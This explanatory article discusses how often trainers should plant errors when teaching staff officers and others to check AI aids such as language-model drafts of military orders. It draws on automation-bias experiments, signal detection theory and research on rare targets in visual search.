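# How often to plant errors when training people to rely on AI aids

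## What are planted errors, and why does their rate matter?

A planted error is a wrong output or missing warning that trainers create on purpose so that trainees learn to check an aid's work. An aid is any automated or AI system that gives a person a warning, diagnosis, draft or recommendation, such as an alarm in a chemical plant or a language model that writes the first version of a military order. Many aids rarely fail in service, so trainees would see almost no failures in a course that copied the real failure rate. Trainers therefore usually plant errors far more often than the aid makes them. Trainees then practise on a less reliable aid than the one they will use at work, and they may learn to distrust it too much.

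A captain on a staff course is reviewing drafts that a language model wrote from a long order from division headquarters. The drafts are summaries of the order, lists of tasks, and courses of action, which are the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. The trainers have left most drafts as the model wrote them, but in some they have changed a unit's designation, moved a deadline or deleted a constraint. The captain does not know which drafts were changed, and she must sign each one or send it back.

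Real staffs meet similar errors. Three captains of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, described in an article for the Modern War Institute how their staff used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool turned a twenty-minute spoken briefing into a draft brigade order in half an hour. The tools also produced wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), invented names for control measures, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains call this danger "hidden confidence", meaning that the text is polished but wrong, and nothing in it marks the error. They report that their section chiefs caught these errors by refusing to treat AI output as validated. That may well be so, but a list of caught errors cannot include the ones everyone missed. Trainers who plant errors know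 where they are, so they can count both those caught and those missed.

The brigade drew up its courses of action by hand because, in the view of its commander, Col. Ryan Bell, language models do not really understand three-dimensional space (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Military schools have been more willing to try them. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which language models helped to analyse courses of action. In the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026), a group of student officers that had no intelligence officer reports using AI to help pick the most likely of five enemy courses of action. Officers may therefore encounter AI-assisted planning in a classroom before any commander allows it in a command post.

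Researchers plant errors too, though usually to measure checking and not to teach it. Accenture and MIT ran a field experiment with 140 research professionals (Fortune, 2024). *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that the participants worked with text from a language model. Some of them saw highlighting on passages that were likely to be wrong, and the researchers added further errors without highlighting to see who would find them. Errors planted in a course, by contrast, are meant to change what people do after the planting stops.

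### Two error rates

The training error rate is the share of an aid's outputs that is wrong during training, including planted errors. The operational error rate is the share that is wrong in routine use.

The running example here is an aid that is wrong in 2% of its outputs in use and in 20% during a course of 50 cases. These rates are illustrative, not measured on a real staff. A draft is wrong if it contains at least one error that would change what a subordinate unit does. On the course, the captain sees 10 wrong drafts and 40 correct ones. Without planted errors, the aid would produce about one wrong draft in 50, so the trainers have to plant about nine. Back at her unit, about one in every 50 drafts she reads will be wrong.

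If the trainee takes the course as a fair sample, she will expect ten times as many errors as the aid makes. This false expectation, which forms when the error rate in training differs from the rate in actual use, is called base-rate distortion. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) examines its consequences in a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI. A worker who overestimates the AI's chance of success tends to rely on it too much, and one who underestimates it goes back to doing the work by hand. The second worker avoids some harmful delegation but also loses some of the AI's benefit. The model shows how a false belief would affect an idealised worker who acted on it consistently. It would take experiments to find out whether a course instils that belief.

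### The habits that trainers want to prevent

Complacency means checking an aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An officer who only glances at a routine supply summary from a reliable aid is not complacent, but would be if they only glanced at a list of targets, where the stakes are higher.

Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't warn of it. For example, the model's summary leaves out a restriction on fires, so the captain doesn't look for one. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation although it is wrong, as when the captain copies an inverted phase line into the order. Trainers who only alter statements in a draft give practice against commission errors but not omission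 errors. Practice against omission errors requires deleting information from the draft, and deletions are harder to notice because they leave nothing on the page to question.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do at work. They found both habits in experts as well as novices, and judged that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experiments in which people experience an aid's failures test these conclusions.

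### Four outcomes of a check

An output is either correct or wrong, and the person who checks it either accepts it or objects. That gives four outcomes.

| | The officer objects | The officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **The output is correct** | Needless rejection | Correct output accepted |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct outputs or rechecking them needlessly. Researchers often measure both more narrowly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Among those cases, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that they did not switch to. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise counts over-reliance only when someone who was right at first adopts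 wrong advice. These measures suit quizzes better than staff work, because an officer who receives a finished draft usually has no first answer to abandon.

Rejecting an aid's correct output is mostly harmless in a classroom, but on duty it uses up the time the aid was supposed to save, and it can have worse consequences. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

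### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the captain lays her 50 drafts along a table, from least to most suspicious-looking. The correct drafts are mostly towards the left and the wrong ones mostly towards the right, but they overlap in the middle because some correct drafts read oddly and some wrong ones read well. She makes a chalk mark somewhere along the table and sends back every draft to the right of it.

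The distance between the two piles is her sensitivity (d′), which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of how ready she is to object. The position of the chalk mark is her criterion (c), which is how much evidence of error she needs before she objects. Both terms come from signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two quantities for language models that check other language models.

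Two proportions are enough to calculate both. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the officer catches and F the share of correct outputs that she needlessly rejects. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve to its left. If the two piles are bell-shaped and equally wide, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A low or negative c means the officer objects readily, but sign conventions vary between papers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a negative value for a tendency to accept advice.

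Two officers on the 50-case course can catch different numbers of errors yet be equally good at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. A lenient officer catches 8 of the 10 wrong drafts and needlessly rejects 4 of the 40 correct ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.1. A strict officer catches 9 and needlessly rejects 8, so H is 0.9 and F is 0.2. Both have a d′ of about 2.1. The strict officer just has a lower threshold for rejecting drafts, with a c of about −0.2 rather than 0.2. An instructor who counted only caught errors would wrongly conclude that the strict officer had learned more.

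How much harm her strictness does depends on the error rate. Suppose both officers keep their habits and check 1,000 outputs in routine use, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Course: 10 wrong, 40 correct | Routine use: 20 wrong, 980 correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient officer** | 8 caught, 4 needless rejections | 16 caught, 98 needless rejections |
| **Strict officer** | 9 caught, 8 needless rejections | 18 caught, 196 needless rejections |

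On the course, the strict officer makes four extra needless rejections for each extra error she catches. In her unit, she makes 49. That could still be a good trade-off if a missed error leads to fratricide and a needless rejection wastes five minutes, but a very bad one if each rejection holds up an order that a battalion is waiting for. The course has given her no practice with the ratio she faces in her unit.

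Trainers would much rather raise sensitivity than move the criterion. A trainee who learns to compare every phase line with the division's order gets better at telling errors from correct output, while one who has merely grown suspicious needs less evidence to call something an error. Accuracy scores do not reliably separate the two changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same point about studies of AI-assisted decisions, where two designs can produce equal accuracy but shift people's evidence thresholds in different ways. Domain expertise did not protect its participants from such shifts.

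### The dilemma

A course with few errors risks teaching complacency. At the operational rate of 2%, the captain would probably see one wrong draft in 50, or none. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that repeated satisfactory results can raise a person's reliance on an AI faster than the AI's quality justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. This perspective paper did not measure the effect, but it describes the worry that leads trainers to plant errors.

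A course with many errors risks teaching distrust. Trainees may carry the strict officer's habits into work where nearly everything they reject is correct.

Another difficulty is that telling trainees about the errors changes how they read. NSCC's *Activity Creation*, a teaching guide from a Canadian college, has students find and correct errors in AI-written text. It advises teachers to label the activity clearly as error correction so that nobody mistakes the faulty text for a model to follow. This is sensible, but it also means that every student reads to find errors, which hardly anybody does twelve hours into a planning cycle. An announced test therefore shows how well people search when they know there are errors to find, and it may not show their ordinary complacency or distrust.

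### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the evidence concerns military staffs. In one of the few experiments that does, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of 516 trials and failed to follow correct advice in 44.4%. At face value, these results suggest that the cadets don't need training to make them more distrustful of AI advice.

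The second figure, however, may include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The paper describes keeping only trials where the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the 44.4% is a share of 516 trials, which is roughly the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. The design also made about half of the advice wrong, a rate no commander would accept from a working aid, and it could not measure omission errors.

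Most of what researchers know about planted errors and error rates comes from process control, aviation, baggage screening and medical imaging. In process control and aviation, people monitor automation that may give a false warning or miss a real problem. This is close to the captain's problem, except that an alarm conveys one simple claim and a draft order contains hundreds. In baggage screening and much of medical imaging, people usually search for a weapon or a tumour rather than an aid's mistake, but the effect of prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target, still applies. A screener judges thousands of bags, each in seconds, and each bag either holds a weapon or does not. A staff officer may read a few drafts a day, can correct one line without rejecting the rest, and may never find out whether a draft she signed was wrong.

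## Does experiencing failures make people check an aid more?

People who have seen an aid fail check it more afterwards than people who were only warned that it might. The extra checking is mostly for the kind of failure they saw, with little or none for other kinds. The best evidence for both points comes from process control. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several experiments in which engineering students operated a simulated spacecraft. Some students experienced a failure of the aid and others only received a warning.

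### The life-support task

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. Its five subsystems control things such as oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide, and normally run automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. The participant must then diagnose the fault, choose a repair from a menu and keep the affected subsystem stable by hand for the sixty seconds the repair takes. If the participant chooses the wrong repair, the fault remains.

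The aid is a program called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent). When it detects a fault, it sounds an alarm, names the cause and lists the steps for dealing with it. In the most automated version, it also carries out those steps after the participant confirms the diagnosis. AFIRA can fail either by not sounding the alarm during a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong cause, which can lead to a commission error.

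Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "connection" icon whenever it appears, about once or twice a minute. These tasks compete for attention with checking the aid.

The display hides most of its readings. To see a tank level, a flow rate or the recent history of a subsystem, the participant must click on it, and the reading disappears after ten seconds. The log of mouse clicks therefore records what each person looked at and when, and the researchers used it to calculate two measures of checking.

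One measure is the number of clicks per minute while AFIRA is silent and all seems well. Someone who opens readings then is checking whether the aid has missed something. The other measure covers the time between an alarm and the repair order. For every fault, the researchers had worked out which steps a careful operator would need to take to test AFIRA's diagnosis. In the later version of the task, the simplest faults needed two readings, and the hardest needed two readings plus two trial interventions in the system. The score is the share of those steps that the participant took, from 0 for accepting the diagnosis without looking at anything relevant to 1 for a full check.

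A staff course could collect similar data by logging which paragraphs of the division's order the captain opened before signing a draft. The log would miss any checks she made from memory or on paper.

### False diagnoses and missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarised the Berlin group's first experiment, which used false diagnoses. Some trainees met occasional false diagnoses while learning to use AFIRA, and the others only heard that failures might occur. In the later test, the first group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not open more readings while AFIRA was silent. They had apparently learned to doubt its diagnoses but not to consider that it might miss a fault.

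That second result came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues designed a new experiment to test whether missed alarms would have the opposite effect. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. Everyone spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use AFIRA, with ten faults spread over three twenty-minute units. The researchers told all of them that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA then handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students, while for the rest it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly.

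The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth, got the next two right, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent** | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| **Omission errors at the first missed alarm** | 80% | 18.2% |
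| **Omission errors at the second missed alarm** | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The experienced group opened about a third more readings in the quiet periods and kept this up through the first nine faults. When AFIRA first missed a fault, 8 of the 10 people in the experienced group noticed, compared with 2 of the 11 others. These counts are the only ones that fit the reported percentages, and the groups are small.

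The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, because the warned group had by then learned from a failure of its own. Such a failure is harmless in a simulator, but a staff that learns this way during real operations must first miss a real restriction on fires.

The experiment compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. It had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped. Eight out of ten people who had heard the warning still missed the first silent fault, so a warning far from guarantees that people will notice one. They probably had the skill to find it, since they had spent a whole session finding faults by hand.

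The training also included feedback, which courses with planted errors could easily leave out. Participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each unit the experimenter told them how well they had done, so everyone in the experienced group learned that AFIRA had missed two faults. If trainers delete a constraint from a draft and never tell the captain, she experiences it as just another draft that looked fine.

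### Learning that stays with one kind of failure

Missed alarms in training did not make participants check diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. When AFIRA eventually gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the participants ordered the repair it recommended, with almost no difference between the groups.

Most of the people who followed the false diagnosis had checked diagnoses poorly all along. During the first nine faults, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the false diagnosis. How much people checked during the quiet periods did not predict who would catch it. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent problems that need separate training.

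Research on simple warning systems offers a way to understand this by separating compliance (acting when a warning sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while the system is quiet). False alarms and missed alarms affect the two differently, although researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance are fully independent. An earlier process-control study by Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to others.

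A later experiment supports the narrower view. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The automation never failed for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for the third. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure in a test. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more operator errors than missed faults did.

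Other evidence suggests that a wrong answer is harder to cope with than no answer. In another process-control experiment, participants grew used to a perfect aid, which then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Their accuracy fell much further when the diagnosis was wrong.

The trainees' learning was narrow but sensible. Those who went on trusting AFIRA's diagnoses had seen only correct ones in training. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to tell a reliable function from an unreliable one as desirable. But people who learn so exactly which function fails may also learn how often it fails, and a course with planted errors gives them a false impression of that rate.

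How far this applies to a language model is uncertain, because AFIRA's alarm and diagnosis are visibly separate functions, whereas a draft order is one continuous text. The captain who has caught a wrong unit designation may become wary of the whole document, or she may start checking only designations. The AutoCAMS results give some reason to expect the second, but participants in those experiments did not have to read a page of prose.

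If the second is right, a course has to include every important kind of error. Suppose the trainers want the captain to see a wrong designation, an inverted phase line, a bad time-distance calculation, an invented control measure and a missing constraint, each in a different draft. In a course of 50 drafts, five would be wrong, or 10%, compared with 2% of the model's drafts in use. Including each kind of error just once would therefore make the error rate five times as high in training as in use, even if the trainers hadn't set out to make the course harder.

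### One early failure

Two missed alarms were enough to change behaviour in the 2008 experiment. The next experiment tested whether a single failure would be enough. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it more fully.

The 88 participants, again engineering students, used the most automated version of AFIRA. They first learned to diagnose faults by hand, and only those who passed a 45-minute test on the second day went on to the experiment. AFIRA made no mistakes during a short introduction, but the researchers told everyone that it was not perfect and that they should cross-check each diagnosis before confirming it.

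Half of the participants received a false first diagnosis in the working session, while the others met no failure at this point. AFIRA then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, depending on the group, followed by a false one. To stop people from guessing when the end was near, the researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, although nobody worked more than four.

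| People who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| **One earlier failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, people who had experienced one earlier failure were less than a quarter as likely to follow the false diagnosis. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it would not have been if one more person with an earlier failure had followed the diagnosis.

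Most of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After five correct diagnoses it was six people against none, but after twenty it was three against two. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors in each condition, they could easily have missed a real one. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that one failure can protect people shortly afterwards than that it protects them after a long run of good advice.

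The timing of the failure matters when applying this to a course. The false diagnosis came at the start of the working session, not during training, so participants had no reason to attribute it to an instructor. A trainee who meets a planted error may assume that the trainers made the mistake and that the real model is better.

Participants could also find out quickly that the diagnosis was false, because the alarm light turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one. A captain who signs a draft order with a deadline moved by six hours gets no such signal. The trainers have to point out the planted error, or the people who missed it, for whom it was intended, will learn nothing from it.

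### Trust and checking

Before each block, the researchers asked participants to rate their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale. They hid the question among 17 others to disguise its purpose. Over the long sessions, success and failure had unequal effects on these ratings.

All participants started with fairly high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, while AFIRA's diagnoses were correct. It dropped sharply after the false diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust fell at once. It was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the early failure. The second failure also lowered trust, but less than the first.

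They explain this with two feedback loops. Good advice raises trust, so people check less, and because the aid is reliable, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. Failures have the opposite effect, and it is stronger.

If the aid is wrong in 20% of its outputs on the 50-case course and 2% in the captain's unit, she sees on average four correct drafts for each wrong one on the course and 49 in her unit. If drafts worked like AFIRA's diagnoses, her trust would not have time to recover between errors on the course but would have ample time in her unit. That is a big assumption, because the figure of 20 comes from a single group of 22 people and one kind of failure.

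Throughout the long session, the group with an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the group that was warned but had no early failure. The gap did not narrow as trust recovered. It was small because the warned group was already checking nearly everything. The extra checks apparently took no significant extra time, so they look like a low-effort precaution, at least on a task where a check means a few clicks.

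The experiment that waited a week before testing also suggests that how much people trust an aid may not match how they use it. Trust initially differed with the kind of training people had received, and those differences disappeared during the test session, but people who had trained with missed faults still followed wrong diagnoses. Asking trainees how much they trust the model could therefore be a very misleading way to measure a course's success. The captain might say she distrusts the model but sign whatever it writes, or compare every phase line with the division's order despite saying she trusts it completely.

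### Looking without seeing

A person can open the right reading without taking it in. The clearest evidence comes from another experiment in the same 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues. Its 56 participants worked either by hand or with one of three versions of AFIRA, each of which did a different amount of the work. Participants with an aid had heard the usual warning but had never seen the aid fail.

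While AFIRA's diagnoses were correct, participants who used it ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of cases for those working by hand. When AFIRA gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 participants with an aid (43%) followed it and got the fault wrong. Of the 14 who worked on the same fault by hand, 13 got it right.

Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong. But they went through the readings at their usual pace, whereas participants who caught the false diagnosis slowed down when the readings did not fit it.

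The 88-person experiment followed this up by stopping the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis and asking them what they had checked and what it had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted the diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but only one could correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The one who knew about the contradictory readings could give no clear reason for accepting AFIRA's diagnosis. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 couldn't recall everything they had checked.

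Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it limits what trainers can conclude from more checking. If the captain opens the division's order beside every draft, she will appear thorough in a log, but she may be looking at both documents without actually comparing them. Trainers would learn more by asking her afterwards what the order says about a particular phase line.

People also check less because they learn which checks they can do without, which isn't carelessness. In the 56-person experiment, participants opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and went on opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. They skipped more of the essential checks when these took more effort. Participants completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, and the users of the most automated aid skipped the most steps on the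 hardest faults. They opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions that would have given a definite answer. A staff officer has the same temptation to skip the harder checks, since checking a unit designation takes seconds but checking a time-distance calculation means redoing it.

### The conflict with the 2010 review

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But Manzey co-wrote that paper and took part in all the Berlin experiments, so an outright contradiction would be odd.

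Part of the conflict comes from the word "prevent". In the 88-person experiment, one early failure reduced commission errors from about 20% to under 5%, which is a large reduction but not prevention. The experiments and the review agree about instructions. Every participant heard a warning, and in each experiment some still followed AFIRA when it was wrong.

The review's remark that simple practice does not overcome complacency also fits the Berlin experiments, in which an aid's successes raised trust. Practice with an aid that never fails gives trainees only successes, whereas practice with staged failures also lets them see the aid go wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite the review in their 2012 article and suggest in the same sentence that training should take experience of failures into account.

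Some of the disagreement remains, because the strongest evidence that failures reduce commission errors came from a failure in the working session, not in training. In the experiment that put missed alarms into training, omission errors fell but commission errors did not. Failures in training have clearly made people check more, but the evidence that they stop people from following bad advice is weaker than the 4.5% suggests.

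The review also found automation bias in experts, but the AutoCAMS participants were newcomers who had learned the task at most a few days earlier. A brigade's operations officer has years of habits in reviewing draft orders. One planted error might have less effect on those habits, or she might need fewer planted errors because she already knows what a bad order looks like. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

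### Some failures against none

The experiments that varied people's earlier experience of the aid compared people who had experienced at least one failure with people who had experienced none. None compared a lower training error rate with a higher one. They support planting errors in a course, but they don't show whether, say, 5% or 20% of drafts should contain errors.

The 88-person experiment comes closest to such a comparison. Among people who had an early failure, one group had seen AFIRA go wrong once in 6 diagnoses (about 17%) before the final diagnosis, and the other once in 21 (about 5%). None of the 22 people in the first group followed the final false diagnosis, and 2 of the 22 in the second did. But the second group had also worked four times as long since the failure, so the experiment can't separate the effects of failure rate and elapsed time, and a difference of two people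 means very little.

The 2008 experiment with missed alarms doesn't help here either, because AFIRA failed about as often in training as in the test. It failed on 2 of 10 faults (20%) in the experienced group's training and on 3 of 14 (21%) in the test, so the training gave those participants a fair picture of how often the aid would fail them. The captain, by contrast, will move from a course where 10 of 50 drafts are wrong to a unit where one in 50 is.

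The researchers also did not report how often participants rejected a correct diagnosis after experiencing failures, so it is unclear whether those who caught more false diagnoses had gained sensitivity or had only shifted their criterion. The extra readings they opened are some evidence of sensitivity, because they gave participants more to base a judgment on. But an officer with little time and a 30-page order may find it easier to send the draft back than to check it.

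## Why not train at the aid's real error rate?

At an error rate of 2%, more than a third of trainees would finish a 50-draft course without seeing the language model make a mistake. Most of the others would see one or two, which is too few for an instructor to judge how well anyone checks. People also tend to discount rare events that they know only from experience, and they are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. These are reasons to show trainees more errors than the aid would make by itself, but they are weaker evidence that errors should make up a larger share of what trainees read.

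### The chance of seeing no errors

Let p be the operational error rate and n the number of drafts on the course. If errors occur independently, the probability that all n drafts are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the captain's course this is 0.98⁵⁰, so about 36% of trainees would see no wrong drafts, about 37% would see exactly one, and only about 26% would see two or more. Bahner and colleagues gave their experienced group two missed alarms.

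A course would have to be much longer to make up for a low error rate. To give a trainee a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, trainers need 149 drafts at an error rate of 2% and 598 at 0.5%. If a careful check takes ten minutes, that is about 25 hours of reading at 2% and 100 hours at 0.5%.

Real errors probably cluster. A badly written order from division may cause errors in every draft the model bases on it, so one trainee sees several errors in a morning and another sees none all week. At the same average rate, clustered errors leave even more trainees seeing none than independent errors would.

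Trainers could keep the error rate at 2% and still make sure every trainee sees the model fail, by giving each of them exactly one wrong draft in 50. A single failure can be useful, since one early false diagnosis made the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment less likely to follow another. But the captain needs to recognise five kinds of error, and showing trainees all five requires a higher rate. With errors left to chance at the natural rate, only about 3 trainees in 1,000 would see five or more wrong drafts in 50.

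Very reliable aids make the problem worse. In his lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users but that the typical user never sees. He recommends letting people experience their first failure in training rather than on duty.

### Too few errors to grade anyone

An instructor also wants to know what share of wrong drafts the captain catches. If her true catch rate is q and she meets k wrong drafts, the standard error of her measured catch rate (the typical distance between the measured and true rates) is √(q(1 − q)/k). With q = 0.5 and k = 5, that is about 0.22, so a captain who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch one of the five, or four.

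| Wrong drafts in the test | Standard error when q = 0.5 | Drafts needed at a 2% error rate | Drafts needed at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 250 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 500 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 1,250 | 125 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 500 |

Even the course with ten wrong drafts has too few to assess individual officers well. Catching nine errors instead of eight doesn't reliably show that an officer is better, and ranking a class on such scores would mostly reflect luck. The results are more useful for judging the course as a whole. If 20 trainees each read five wrong drafts, the instructor has 100 results to average, although these are less informative than 100 independent results if everyone reads the same five drafts.

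Researchers who study rare targets have the same difficulty. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that his laboratory turned to volunteers with no medical training because they could work through 2,000 images at 2% prevalence, which yields 40 targets. A radiologist reads thousands of cases only over the course of a year. Staff officers read even more slowly than radiologists.

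### Why a short run of good drafts misleads

People often treat a rare event differently when they have read its probability than when they have learned it from experience. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Because of it, telling the captain that the model is wrong in 2% of its drafts, without changing the error rate in training, may not have the same effect as letting the captain experience the errors.

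In *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons and showed them what each click paid. The participants' choices suggested they gave rare outcomes too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared people who read the odds with people who sampled the options freely before making one choice.

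In one of their problems, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the people who read these numbers, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling.

Much of the difference comes from small samples. Participants typically drew about 15 times, roughly seven from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss, and to that person the gamble seems risk-free. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices and confirmed that small samples were the main cause but not the only one. The gap was largest where people had sampled too little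 to see every outcome, but some of it remained when their samples matched the true odds. It also varied with the kind of problem and was larger when one option was certain.

These choices involved only small sums, while deciding whether to reopen a 30-page order also involves effort and attention. Still, the source of people's knowledge also seems to matter when they search for something. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites earlier findings that expectations about how common targets are affect a search differently depending on whether those expectations come from experience or instructions.

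The captain's experience would be even more misleading than a gambler's, because a gambler knows when he draws the large loss, while she may never hear about an error she missed. If she catches half of all wrong drafts, the model appears to her to fail 1% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance that she notices no failure in 50 drafts rises from 36% to about 61%.

### What rarity does to a search

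Experiments on visual search show that rarity also changes how people look for things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers searched artificial displays that loosely resembled X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the targets were no harder to see. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

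The displays produced hardly any false alarms, so it was difficult to tell whether observers had become worse at recognising targets or just less willing to report them. Wolfe's laboratory then used harder, more realistic images of luggage in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Observers missed 20% of targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2% prevalence, where they also made fewer false alarms. They had become less willing to report a weapon (a shift in criterion), with no significant change in their ability to recognise one (sensitivity).

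The lenient officer described earlier catches 80% of wrong drafts and needlessly rejects 10% of correct ones. If her catch rate fell from 80% to 54%, as the luggage observers' did, and her sensitivity stayed the same, she would reject only about 2% of correct drafts. In 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, she would catch 11 errors instead of 16 and reject 21 correct drafts instead of 98.

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved the criterion towards "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. The paper also lacked usable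 data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. In the study that Wolfe describes, radiologists took a high-prevalence test of 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. The researchers also added the same 100 cases to the hospital's normal workload over many months, where cancer was rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the normal workload, more than double their miss rate in the test.

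### When nobody confirms the answer

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted more in experiments where observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

A course at the real error rate could therefore produce the habit it was meant to prevent. An instructor who goes over each of the captain's 50 drafts with her will say about 49 times that the draft was fine and perhaps once that it was wrong. This feedback lets her learn from the one failure, but it also shows her how rare failures are.

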